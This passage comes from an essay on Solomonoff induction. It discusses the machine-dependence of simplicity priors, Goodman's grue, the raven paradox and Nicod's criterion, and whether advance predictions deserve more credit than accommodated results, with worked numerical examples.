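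Blaine replies that Yudkowsky came up with the argument while thinking about Solomonoff induction, so the theory deserves credit for it. A LessWrong commenter, TAG, rightly complained that Ashley deserved an answer to her objection, "not a claim about who invented what first!"

The argument also doesn't show that the simpler of any two given theories must get more weight. A participant in the *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* thread conceded that the argument is consistent with high probabilities for some very complex hypotheses. A theory a billion bits long could start with a weight of 0.9, as long as the other theories shared the remaining 0.1.

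We can get a little more from counting if we give all programs of the same length equal weight. If all 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ were programs, each could get at most 2^(−ℓ) of the total weight. But the same argument applies to texts written in letters, where each of the 26^n texts of n letters could get at most 26^(−n).

Later in the dialogue, Blaine gives better reasons to prefer program length to its rivals. One is that it does not penalise a theory merely for positing more stars. When someone first suggested that hazy patches in the sky such as Andromeda were enormous numbers of distant stars, opponents invoked Occam's razor because the suggestion multiplied the stars. Program length penalises extra lines of code because each is a choice among alternatives that must share the available probability, but producing more stars from the same lines requires no further choice.

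Another reason is that a prior that penalises long computations would give quantum mechanics a low probability if, as most experts suspect, ordinary computers need exponentially more time to simulate quantum ones. Blaine says such a prior would make a working quantum computer with a million quantum bits about as improbable as a set of physical laws with a million equations.

These are good reasons, but they come from the history of science. Blaine rejects the rival measures because they give the wrong answers about galaxies and quantum mechanics, and we know the right answers from observation. The finite supply of probability plays no part in the choice between measures. Other critics would not measure length at all. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, asks whether an explanation is hard to vary.

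Blaine's third example is less successful. He says that diffraction explains rainbows more simply than Jehovah does, because a program for Jehovah would have to include a mind, with anger, memory and plans. Ashley answers that Abraham Lincoln also had a complicated brain, and nobody concludes that mechanical rules must have done what Lincoln did. Once a program can model people, adding one more person takes little extra code. Blaine partly concedes the point. The weights belong to programs that predict everything observed so far, so even on one machine, the amount of code a theory of rainbows adds depends on what the rest of the program already contains.

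### When two machines disagree

Suppose theory North takes 100 bits on machine A and 110 on machine B, while theory South takes 110 bits on A and 100 on B. A difference of 10 bits changes a theory's prior weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, so North starts out favored by that factor on A, and South by the same factor on B.

| Evidence so far | Odds of North to South on machine A | Odds of North to South on machine B |
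|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 : 1 | 1 : 1,024 |
| Favors North by 10 bits | 1,048,576 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Favors North by 20 bits | about 1.07 billion : 1 | 1,024 : 1 |

Evidence that favors North by 20 bits makes both machines prefer it. If North gives each outcome the correct probability of 90% while South always gives 50%, North gains 0.531 bits per observation on average, as the better weather service did. The machines then agree on which theory is ahead after about 19 observations, and the evidence reaches 20 bits after about 38.

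The invariance theorem limits such disagreements. Machine A can run any program written for B if it first reads a translator. If the translator is c bits long, every hypothesis needs at most c more bits on A than on B. A translator in the other direction sets the corresponding limit for B. In the example, a difference of 10 bits each way shifts the odds by a factor of 2^20. If the translators were 1,000 bits each, the odds could shift by a factor of up to 2^2000.

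But people normally use the razor when two theories fit the data equally well. The evidence then favors neither, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 on one machine and 1 to 1,024 on the other. The invariance theorem helps most when one theory fits better than the other, which is when we need the razor least.

Researchers usually deal with this by trusting only results that hold for every machine (*Realism about the external world*, 2026), so the choice of machine hardly matters to the field's theorems. "North is simpler than South" does not hold for every machine. By the representation theorem, for any two different hypotheses, some machine favors the first and another favors the second.

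Solomonoff had hoped for an objective starting point like that of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted degrees of confirmation to follow from logic alone. By 1952 Carnap had moved from one preferred measure to a range of them, with a parameter for the user to set. Solomonoff later made a similar move when he accepted the choice of machine as prior information. Sterkenburg cites Markus Müller, who tried in 2010 to define a version that doesn't depend on the machine and concluded that the dependence can't be removed completely. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove it either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the average belongs to the same class of priors. Taking the average also requires deciding how much weight each machine gets.

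Blaine replies that data quickly correct a bad choice. He and Ashley try to design a machine that will keep giving the most weight to a foolish hypothesis, "the next bit is 1 with probability 99%", when half of the bits are 0s. They give this hypothesis a one-bit program and Laplace's rule of succession a 200-bit program. Each 1 roughly doubles the foolish program's weight relative to Laplace's rule, and each 0 divides it by 50. The foolish program therefore loses more than 2 bits per observation on average, and Laplace's rule overtakes it in fewer than 100 observations, or less than two seconds at sixty observations a second.

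Ashley concludes that the delusion needs an extreme bias against every alternative. If the machine needed two billion bits to specify a fair coin, the foolish program would last for about a billion observations, or roughly half a year. If it needed 10^100 bits, no one would live to see the correction. Blaine admits that logic alone can't forbid such a machine, but he says that a good epistemology makes mistakes obvious without making them impossible, and that proposing this machine makes the mistake obvious.

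Convergence partly supports him. If a computable process generates the data, forecasts converge to the true probabilities whichever machine is used. Sterkenburg points out that forecasts need not converge on every individual sequence, and Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that computable approximations do not always converge.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem of odd languages famous in 1955, before anyone had applied program length to it. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

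Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that it is more complicated than "green". People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same puzzle arises when simplicity is measured by program length. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, the green hypothesis on an ordinary machine is the program "always 0". The grue hypothesis switches to 1 after roughly the millionth emerald, and it needs about 20 more bits to say where the switch comes. The odds are therefore about a million to one for green. A second machine works the same way but reverses every bit it prints after that position. On this machine, "always 0" produces the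 grue sequence, and a program for green emeralds needs the extra 20 bits to undo the reversal. The odds are then about a million to one for grue, and observing a million green emeralds does not change them.

A machine can give a large weight to a switch at one position, or at a thousand, but it can't give the same large weight to a switch at every position, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. On every universal machine, therefore, the probability of another 0 after an unbroken run of 0s approaches 1 as the run grows. The machine with the reversal makes a bad forecast at the switch, loses about 20 bits and then recovers. This result doesn't depend on the language, but it only concerns the long run. For any particular date, some universal machine gives a high probability to the emeralds turning blue then.

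Sterkenburg reads Goodman's riddle as a lesson about priors. Past data always contain many patterns that one could project into the future, and in a Bayesian method the prior determines which of them we take seriously. Solomonoff induction gives both green and grue some prior weight, and the choice of universal Turing machine determines which gets more.

### Whether the razor is written in

Once someone has chosen a machine, the usual definition of Solomonoff induction includes a preference for short programs. A program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight, whatever theory it encodes. But every allowed weighting is a preference for short programs on some machine, so this preference rules out only zero weights and weights that no program can approximate. As a rule for choosing between theories, Occam's razor is therefore a feature of one way of writing the definition. A much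 weaker rule can be derived, which is that weights must eventually shrink along any list of the hypotheses.

Scientists usually mean something more specific by simplicity, such as few kinds of entity or equations with a lot of symmetry. Solomonoff induction could learn to favor such theories. Blaine observes that once programs that use differential equations have predicted the data well, further differential equations add little to their length, because the programs already contain the language for them. Even on a machine where physical theories at first required long programs, new ones would come to need little extra code. I think this is the best reply to the problem of odd languages, because the working language then comes largely from experience. But it gives up the claim that the razor was there at the start. If theories with many special cases kept predicting better, the mixture would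 learn to favor them.

Blaine's other reply, that we can recognise a ridiculous machine when we see one, is reasonable as practical advice. He suggests that a sensible machine should need only a few parts to build under the laws of our universe. But then we have to judge which machines are simple before we can use the formula, so the formula can't justify that judgment. Sterkenburg similarly objects to advising engineers to build in a preference for simplicity. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so it already prefers simplicity in some sense, and the advice is empty until someone says which sense.

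Statistical learning theory may offer a better justification of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a recent argument from that field by Sterkenburg, who calls it "an honest epistemic justification". The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. The paper objects that "simplicity" remains vague and that its relevance to decisions is unclear.

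A standard calculation from that field shows how such an argument can work. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong at least 10% of the time. The chance that it fits 100 independent observations perfectly is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. With 1,000 hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all the data is at most 2.7%. With a million, we would need about 66 more observations to get the same guarantee. So a good fit is stronger evidence when it comes from a small set of candidates. The candidates can be short or long, but we must choose the set before we see the data.

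## Counting instances as support for a general law

Most people who have seen many ravens, all of them black, come to believe that all ravens are black. This belief rests on two rules. The first is that evidence can make a general law probable, even though nobody will ever check every case. The second is Nicod's criterion, named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod, by which anything that is both F and G supports the claim that all Fs are Gs, so every black raven supports "all ravens are black". Solomonoff induction obeys the first rule but violates the second, though the two sound alike. Some older theories of induction violate even the first.

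### Laws with zero probability

After n black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next raven a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. The probability of n black ravens in a row is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

This probability tends to zero as n grows, so the law that every raven in an endless series is black has probability zero from the start, and no evidence can raise it.

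The law's probability is not much higher if the number of ravens is finite. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that if there are N ravens, the probability that all are black after we see n black ones is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With a million ravens, seeing 10,000 black ones would make the law only 1% probable. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, and his rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise the next day. The same rule gives only an even chance that it will rise every day for the next 5,000 years.

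Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace how people reacted to such results. In 1847 the logician Augustus De Morgan accepted the calculation and attributed our greater confidence to our long experience that nature follows uniform laws. In 1939 Harold Jeffreys objected that the rule's low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

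Carnap's 1952 system has the same fault. Its parameter, λ, controls how slowly one learns. If the system gives black and non-black equal initial probabilities, then after n black ravens the probability that the next is black is (n + λ/2)/(n + λ), which is Laplace's rule when λ is 2. Li (2014), in *Why Inductive Logic Needs Solomonoff Prior?*, proves that the law gets probability zero for every positive λ. An endless run without exceptions has a positive probability only if the chances of an exception at each step add up to a finite number. In Carnap's system those chances shrink roughly as 1/n, so their sum is infinite.

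Carnap assumed that a forecast should depend only on how many things we have seen and how many of them were of the kind in question. In 1966 Jaakko Hintikka let the forecast also depend on how many different kinds had turned up, which gives general laws a positive probability. Sandy Zabell later got the same result by removing only the part of Carnap's assumption that rules out such laws, a repair Li finds a little ad hoc.

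### Giving the law some weight

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane had published a simpler repair in 1932, which was to give the law some weight of its own and leave the rest to Laplace's rule. The law gives n black ravens a probability of 1, and Laplace's rule gives them 1/(n + 1), so the observations multiply the odds on the law by n + 1. If the law starts with a weight of 0.001, its probability after n black ravens is

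0.001 × (n + 1) / (0.001 × (n + 1) + 0.999).

For 10,000 ravens this is 10.001/11, or about 0.91.

| Black ravens seen | Probability of the law | Chance that the next 10,000 are all black | The same chance under Laplace's rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

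If the law is false, the repair adds very little to the total log loss. The first white raven eliminates the law, and the forecasts are then exactly those of Laplace's rule. Over any sequence, the extra loss is at most −log₂ 0.999, or about 0.0014 bits.

One could also give up strict laws. Under Laplace's rule, 10,000 black ravens make it 99.995% probable that at least 99.9% of ravens are black, which may be enough for someone who only wants to forecast the next few ravens. Hutter finds this reasonable but unattractive, and prefers to give the strict law some prior weight. But then other special cases, such as a fair coin or die, deserve weight too. He suggests giving weight to every chance that a program can compute, and uses this to motivate Solomonoff's prior.

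In Solomonoff induction, every program that never outputs a non-black raven adds its weight to the law's prior probability. A ten-bit program would add 1/1,024, close to the 0.001 above. The length of such programs depends on the universal machine, but every universal machine has some, so the law's prior probability is always above zero. If a computable process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, the law's probability tends to 1. The rule that evidence can make laws probable therefore follows from Solomonoff induction, at least for laws that hold in a computable world.

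### Black until day X

The probability approaches 1 very slowly. Suppose we see one raven a day. A rival hypothesis is that ravens are black until day X and white afterwards. Like grue, it fits everything seen before the change as well as the law does, and has less weight only because its program needs extra code.

Specifying X takes roughly log₂ X + 2 log₂ log₂ X bits, which gives the rival about 1/(X × (log₂ X)²) of the law's weight. After n days, the rivals with X greater than n together have about 0.7/log₂ n of the law's weight, which is 7% after a thousand days and 3.5% after a million. Halving that share requires squaring the number of days. Laplace's rule, by contrast, loses nine tenths of its weight relative to the law each time the number of black ravens observed grows tenfold.

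Even this estimate is too optimistic, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A short program can specify 10^100, so the rival that changes on day 10^100 keeps a fair amount of weight for longer than anyone could observe. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, show that the remaining doubt about the law shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

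After a million black ravens, the rival hypothesis that ravens stop being black the next day has about 1/400,000,000 of the weight of the law that all ravens are black. One can therefore be almost certain that tomorrow's raven will be black and still have real doubt about the law.

### The raven paradox

Nicod's criterion leads to a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel made famous in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement. If equivalent statements have the same support, the apple also supports the claim that all ravens are black, even though it seems irrelevant to the color of ravens.

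The standard Bayesian answer is that a green apple does support the law that all ravens are black, but only negligibly, because there are so many more non-black things than ravens. Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, objects that negligible amounts add up. Suppose non-black things are a million times as common as ravens, and half of all ravens are black if the law is false. A black raven then doubles the odds on the law, while a green apple raises them by only about one part in two million. But we see about a million non-black non-ravens for every black raven, and together these multiply the odds by about 1.65. A grandmother who had never seen a raven could therefore have better evidence about their color than a grandchild who had seen one, just because she had lived longer. Karmon concludes that non-black non-ravens should give the law no support, and that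 prior probabilities alone can't explain why.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed the raven paradox as unsolved for Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter answer it by rejecting Nicod's criterion. In their version, each observed object is either a raven or not, and either black or not. An observation supports the law that all ravens are black if it raises the law's probability.

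The first example is a machine built so that observing a black raven lowers the probability of the law that all ravens are black. It gives a weight of 1/2 to "non-black non-ravens forever", 1/4 to "black ravens forever" and almost 1/4 to "one black raven, then non-black ravens forever". The first two hypotheses are compatible with the law, so the law's initial probability is at least 75%. The first observation is a black raven, which eliminates the hypothesis with weight 1/2. The two main remaining hypotheses have almost equal weight and only one is compatible with the law, so the law's probability drops to about 50%.

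The general case works the same way. Take all programs that fit the observations so far, and let the letters stand for their total weights:

| What the program does next | Never prints a non-black raven | Prints one later |
|---|---|---|
| Prints something other than the new observation | A | B |
| Prints the new observation | C | D |
| Prints nothing more | E | – |

The law's probability changes from (A + C + E)/(A + B + C + D + E) to C/(C + D). It falls exactly when D × (A + E) is greater than B × C.

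The silent programs in group E have stopped printing and will never print a non-black raven, so they count in the law's favor until the next observation eliminates them. Leike and Hutter prove that, because of such programs, the law's probability falls infinitely often on every computable sequence that obeys the law, even an unbroken run of black ravens. In their proof, a short program copies the sequence and stops printing at a position it finds by searching. A program that prints a wrong observation at the same position needs more code, because it has to specify the position. At infinitely many positions, the silent programs therefore have enough weight that eliminating them lowers the law's probability.

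That result holds for the original, unnormalised version of Solomonoff's prior. The normalised version rescales the probabilities at each step, as the forecast formula in the first section does, so silent programs get no probability. With this version, on any computable sequence that obeys the law, every observation after some point raises the law's probability.

Nicod's criterion still fails in the normalised version. Suppose we have seen only green apples for a very long time. The law that all ravens are black is then almost certain, partly because there may be no ravens at all. If a black raven now appears, it refutes the programs that predicted apples forever. A fixed share of the remaining programs later print a white raven, so the law becomes less probable. A comment on a blog post by the philosopher Pruss (2018) quotes a similar example from Patrick Maher. "All unicorns are white"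 is almost certainly true because there are almost certainly no unicorns, so finding a white unicorn could make it less probable.

Solomonoff induction avoids the paradoxical conclusion, as Leike and Hutter say, but only in the sense that the argument for that conclusion fails. By their own theorem, once the normalised predictor has seen enough green apples in an endless row of them, each further apple raises the probability that all ravens are black. In this case an unexpected black raven lowers that probability. Both effects are the reverse of what most people would expect.

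Their theorems hold for every universal machine but not for every kind of data. If each observation is drawn at random from the three kinds that the law allows, whether an observation raises or lowers the law's probability may depend on the machine and on which observations happen to be drawn.

### Good's crows

The statistician I. J. Good had rejected the criterion almost fifty years earlier without using Solomonoff induction. His paper *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967) describes two possible worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

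The chance of this is 100/1,000,100 in the first world and 1,000/1,001,001 in the second, about ten times as high. If the worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

Good also explains why the criterion seems right. People who think about black crows usually imagine that they already have a crow and are checking its color. Learning that the crow is black supports the law by a factor of 1.001, but learning that the bird is a crow counts against the law by a factor of 10, because crows are more common in the second world.

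Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that the example doesn't bear on the criterion, which concerns only the statement that something is a crow and black, without any other information. He found it "undeniable" that this statement alone supports the law. But a Bayesian can't say what a statement supports without a prior, and on the machine described above even the first black raven lowers the law's probability. Hempel's reply also protects the criterion only for people who know nothing else about the world, so nobody could use the criterion as advice.

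### Which one is at fault?

It would be circular to reject Nicod's criterion just because Solomonoff induction violates it. Leike and Hutter quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who complained that when mathematics conflicts with intuition, people reject the mathematics when they should educate their intuition. Yet Laplace's rule was also respectable mathematics, and Jeffreys was right to trust his intuition over it. We need some way to tell when intuition should override the mathematics.

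If we repeatedly flip a coin to choose one of Good's two worlds and then draw a bird from it, about 91 in 100 of the black crows we draw will come from the world with the white crow, where the law is false. Anyone who takes each black crow as support for the law will therefore do badly at guessing which world it came from. We can find this out by counting, without any theory of induction. In Leike and Hutter's example, which needs no numbers, a friend collects atypical objects, so a black raven in her collection is no reason to think that all ravens are black.

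We can also look for the assumption that produces the clash and judge it separately. Laplace's rule can't support general laws because it gives them zero prior probability, and nobody had a good reason for that. Some of the violations of Nicod's criterion in Solomonoff induction have an equally doubtful source. If we record only ravens, as black or non-black, the normalised predictor never violates the criterion, while the unnormalised one violates it infinitely often. These violations come entirely from counting programs that produce no further output in the law's favour, so the formalism is at fault here. Normalising removes them and never increases the log loss.

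The failures with the crows and the green apples remain, because they depend on what we can infer from coming across a raven at all. But if we already know that something is a raven, finding that it is black never makes the law less probable, because the law gives "black" a probability of 1 and no rival can give it more. This narrower rule holds for every prior that gives the law some weight, so it follows from both Solomonoff induction and Haldane's mixture.

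## Testing a theory on predictions made in advance

The support that black ravens gave to "all ravens are black" depended only on the number seen, not on whether they were seen before or after someone proposed the law. Many scientists think the order should matter. They trust a theory more for predicting a result than for agreeing with one that its author already knew and built the theory to fit. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known results "accommodation", and they call the view that prediction gives stronger support "predictivism".

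The dispute is old, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. In the 1840s William Whewell argued that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers made much of them. The formula of Solomonoff induction gives a theory no extra credit for predicting a result in advance, which fits Mill's view, but it also explains most of what Whewell had noticed.

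### A formula without dates

A program's weight depends on its length and how well it fits the data. Every program is in the mixture from the start, and neither the formula for the mixture nor Sterkenburg's step-by-step version of the updating has a term for when someone first thought of the hypothesis.

In one respect every program predicts in advance, because it must give a probability to the next bit before reading it. But a program's code can already contain the bits. A program that stores 0110100010 as its prediction gives each of the ten bits a probability of 1, whether its author wrote it before the bits appeared or copied them afterwards. The only protection against copying is that storing bits makes a program longer, which lowers its prior weight.

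Hutter uses this to answer what Bayesians call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory did not predict before Einstein's general relativity explained it. Someone already certain of a fact can't raise a theory's probability by learning it again, so it seems unclear how the drift can support Einstein's theory. Hutter answers that a theory's starting weight depends only on its Kolmogorov complexity, whatever anyone knows about Mercury. The drift then changes that weight as any other observation would. Hutter adds that fitting a theory to the evidence makes it more complex, so "cheats are automatically penalized".

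That is true of storing the evidence but not of using it. Suppose an astronomer tries hundreds of curves against a planet's recorded positions and settles on an ellipse. The code for an ellipse is equally short however many curves the astronomer tried first, so the search adds no penalty.

### Ten results like coin flips

Suppose an experiment has ten results, each of which could go either way, like a fair coin flip. One theory, L bits long, predicts all ten correctly. Another theory has 1,024 variants, one for each possible set of results, and its author picks the matching variant after seeing the results. Specifying one of the 1,024 (2^10) variants takes ten more bits. For simplicity, assume the program for a fair coin is also L bits long.

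| Program | Length (bits) | Log loss on the ten results (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed theory | L | 0 | L |
| Variant picked to fit | L + 10 | 0 | L + 10 |
| Fair coin | L | 10 | L + 10 |

The fixed theory ends with 1,024 times the weight of the fair coin. The results raise the fitted variant's weight relative to the coin's by the same factor, but the variant started with only 1/1,024 of the coin's weight, so it ends with the same weight as the coin. This holds whether the author picks the variant or the results eliminate the other 1,023 from the mixture.

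Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* makes the same calculation for the six flips HTTHHT. A program that stores the sequence gives it 64 times the probability that a fair coin does, but needs six more bits of code. If the penalty for extra code were any smaller, we would eventually conclude that all fair coins are fixed.

Theories can be fitted to evidence to different degrees. If a theory is picked from only eight variants, specifying which one takes three bits, so the theory keeps seven of its ten bits and ends with 128 times the coin's weight. This counts against the most extreme form of predictivism, which says that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere defended that view by arguing that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". In Colin Howson's counterexample, we draw many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back, and then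 propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is about the proportion we drew. The draws support this hypothesis even though we built it to fit them.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 draws were black. Picking 70% from the 101 whole percentages takes less than 7 bits, and the resulting hypothesis loses about 119 fewer bits than a fair coin. It therefore comes out about 112 bits ahead, even though we built it entirely from the data.

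### Why people need the rule

People rarely know how many variants they have chosen from. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many experiences of infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced some.

Suppose researchers make 200 comparisons, and chance makes one in 20 look impressive. About ten will then look impressive even if there are no real links. An impressive result favors a real link by at most 20 to 1, or 4.3 bits, but it takes 7.6 bits to single out one pair from 200. A reader who sees only the published correlation counts the 4.3 bits and misses the 7.6. If the researchers now name the pair and test it on new children, a second success can add another 4.3 bits, and no more bits are needed to single out the pair.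 That would put the theory about one bit ahead.

Hindsight bias makes the counting harder, because once we know a result we easily believe that our theory implied it. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* illustrates this with two early students of gravity. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want. After a rock falls, he says his theory gave falling a probability of 100%. His rival Grek suspects he would have said the same about flying upwards if the rock had done that, but she can't prove it, so she proposes that everyone state their probabilities first. Thag then gives 100% to both "up" and "down", which anyone can see is a mistake.

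Arbital adds that the rule matters much less for formal theories, whose predictions anyone can work out. People knew about the tides and the elliptical orbits of the planets before Newton proposed his theory, but it still deserved a lot of credit for them because others could derive them from his laws. A program is the extreme case, since everyone who runs it gets the same probabilities.

The best account of the rule along these lines is probably the one that Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose. Overfitting means matching the accidental errors in the data as well as the pattern. In their example, Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. One way to compare the results is the Akaike score:

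score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

If we know both scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. But if we don't know the scores or the methods, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. In Solomonoff induction, code length guards against it, as the subtracted term does.

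*What is overfitting* (2021) quotes Belkin's remark, about modern machine learning, that fitting noisy training data exactly "does not necessarily result in poor generalization". Solomonoff induction can still use such methods, because a program in the mixture can contain a learning method and rerun it on the data so far, without storing the fitted parameters. The program may therefore be short even when the fitted model is enormous. The mixture scores the program on the next bit, which the method has not yet seen.

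### Whether timing matters in itself

So far, prediction has mattered only as a sign of something else, such as a theory with few adjustable parts. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that this makes it matter how a hypothesis came into existence, in a way that no existing account of justification can explain.

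The hardest case for Solomonoff induction comes from Patrick Maher, who defended a version of predictivism in his 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 coin flips that show no pattern, then lists them and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 are right. Most of us would trust the second person more about the last flip, even though the theory and the flips are the same in both cases.

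The mixture would too, provided that its observations include what the two people said and when. The list of 100 results alone has the same length in both cases, and a list ending in tails is about as long. But some programs predict that each flip will match the second person's call. Suppose these programs start with only a billion-billionth of the weight of programs that treat the calls as guesses. Each correct call doubles their relative weight, so after 99 they are ahead by more than 600 billion to one. The mixture therefore comes to rely on the second person's calls, as it did on the better weather service's forecasts. The first person recited the results only after the flips, which doesn't show any ability to predict them.

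Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally credible. Solomonoff induction also gives this result, because a short program now predicts the next flip without relying on either of them.

Roger White argues for a strong version of predictivism. He compares a theorist to an archer and says a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist's aim at the truth is reliable. On his view, prediction would keep some of its advantage even for someone who knew all the evidence available to science, because we can't be sure how reliable our methods and instruments are. But their reliability is also a fact about the world, and the programs in Solomonoff induction can model it differently. White's argument is a further reason to keep records of who predicted what.

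Such records can also favor accommodation. Dellsén points out that people have a motive to fake data that would confirm an existing hypothesis. This kind of fraud is less likely if the data came first and the hypothesis was built around them.

None of this makes the date important in itself, and Worrall denies that it is in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He thinks what matters is whether a theory needed the data to fix something it had left open. The wave theory of light does not settle the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can use the bright and dark fringes from a two-slit experiment to work it out. Worrall says that these fringes support the completed theory only if there is independent support for the wave theory. In Solomonoff induction, the fringes first have to offset the penalty for specifying the digits of the wavelength, but any further detail in the pattern that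 the theory gets right counts in its favor, even without independent support.

### Theories that risk refutation

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must not only make predictions but also forbid something, so that observation could refute it. He complained that the psychologists Freud and Adler could explain both a man who drowned a child and a man who died saving one. Deutsch similarly objects to explanations that are easy to vary.

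Much of Popper's demand follows from the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If Thag's theory fits equally well whether a rock falls, rises or does something else, it can give each outcome only a third. Grek gives falling 95% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. When the rock falls, the evidence favors her theory by nearly 3 to 1. If it had risen, the evidence would have favored Thag's by about 13 to 1. A theory can gain on a rival only by giving the actual outcome more probability than the rival does, which means giving some other outcome less.

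"The gods did it" seems to avoid this risk because it is compatible with anything, but it doesn't help predict the data. *Occam's Razor* gives the example of a witch blamed for the sequence 0101010101. Someone who blames the witch still has to spell out all ten digits, as in "she made the sequence come out 0101010101", so mentioning her only makes the message longer. Without the digits, the theory spreads its probability over every possible sequence and predicts no better than a fair coin. This holds even on a universal machine where "witch" takes a single bit.

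A reader objected that a witch would surely be more likely to make a neat pattern than a random one. In that case, the predictions come from the preference for neat patterns, which we can put in a program without the witch. The argument doesn't apply to gods with definite habits. A program for a god who sends rain every Friday rules out dry Fridays, so its predictions can succeed or fail like any other program's.

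Solomonoff induction keeps Popper's strict treatment of refuted theories, since a program that rules out what happens permanently loses all its weight. But it doesn't require theories to be refutable. The program for a fair coin rules out no sequence, and if the data really are random, it does better than nearly every other program.

The severity also applies only to whole programs, which contain far more than a scientific law. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not where Newton's theory put it. Programs that combined Newton's laws with seven planets predicted its position badly, but longer programs that added an eighth planet predicted it well, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two people who had calculated where to look, later proposed another new planet to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, but general relativity explained it without one. By Popper's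 logic, both anomalies refuted Newton's theory. According to Arbital, a Bayesian treats them differently because only in Mercury's case did a rival theory come to predict much better.

Under the formula, evidence can make a theory probable, contrary to Popper's claim that it never does. In an example from Arbital, Galileo times a ball dropped from a tower. His theory gives a 90% probability to a reading of three seconds, while Aristotle's vaguer theory gives it 20%. A reading of three seconds therefore favors Galileo's theory by 4.5 to 1, or about 2.2 bits. If his theory needs 20 more bits of code than Aristotle's, ten such readings are enough to make it the more probable of the two. Popper wanted scientists to accept theories that survive testing "tentatively", but it is hard to see why they should if survival is no evidence of truth.

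### Does the rule count against completeness?

Solomonoff induction has no rule that gives a theory extra weight just for being proposed before the data, and adding one would make its forecasts worse. The fitted variant in the ten-result example already carries a ten-bit penalty for being one of 1,024. A further discount for having been fitted would penalize it twice for the same thing. It would also mean that two people with the same program and the same observations, including everything anyone had said about the experiment, should bet differently on the next result because one of them had thought of the program earlier. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", and he seems to have been right that the date alone doesn't matter.

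The rule is therefore not an objection to Solomonoff induction as an ideal of prediction. An ideal that counts exactly doesn't need the rule to correct for bad counting, and the mixture can learn whatever the rule reflects about people's methods or honesty.

As advice to scientists, "count the bits" is a poor replacement for "test theories on predictions made in advance." No program can compute the length of the shortest program for every theory, and that length depends on the choice of universal machine. Most theories outside physics aren't precise enough to turn into code. Like other rules for limited reasoners, the rule about advance predictions relies on something people can check. Readers of a new paper can't see how many hypotheses the researchers tried and dropped, but they can find out whether the researchers predicted the result before running the experiment. This may be why lying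 about when a prediction was made seems so serious. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to predict data she has already gathered, and quote Gardner's judgment that this is "akin to fabricating experimental results".

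## Seeking explanations as well as predictions

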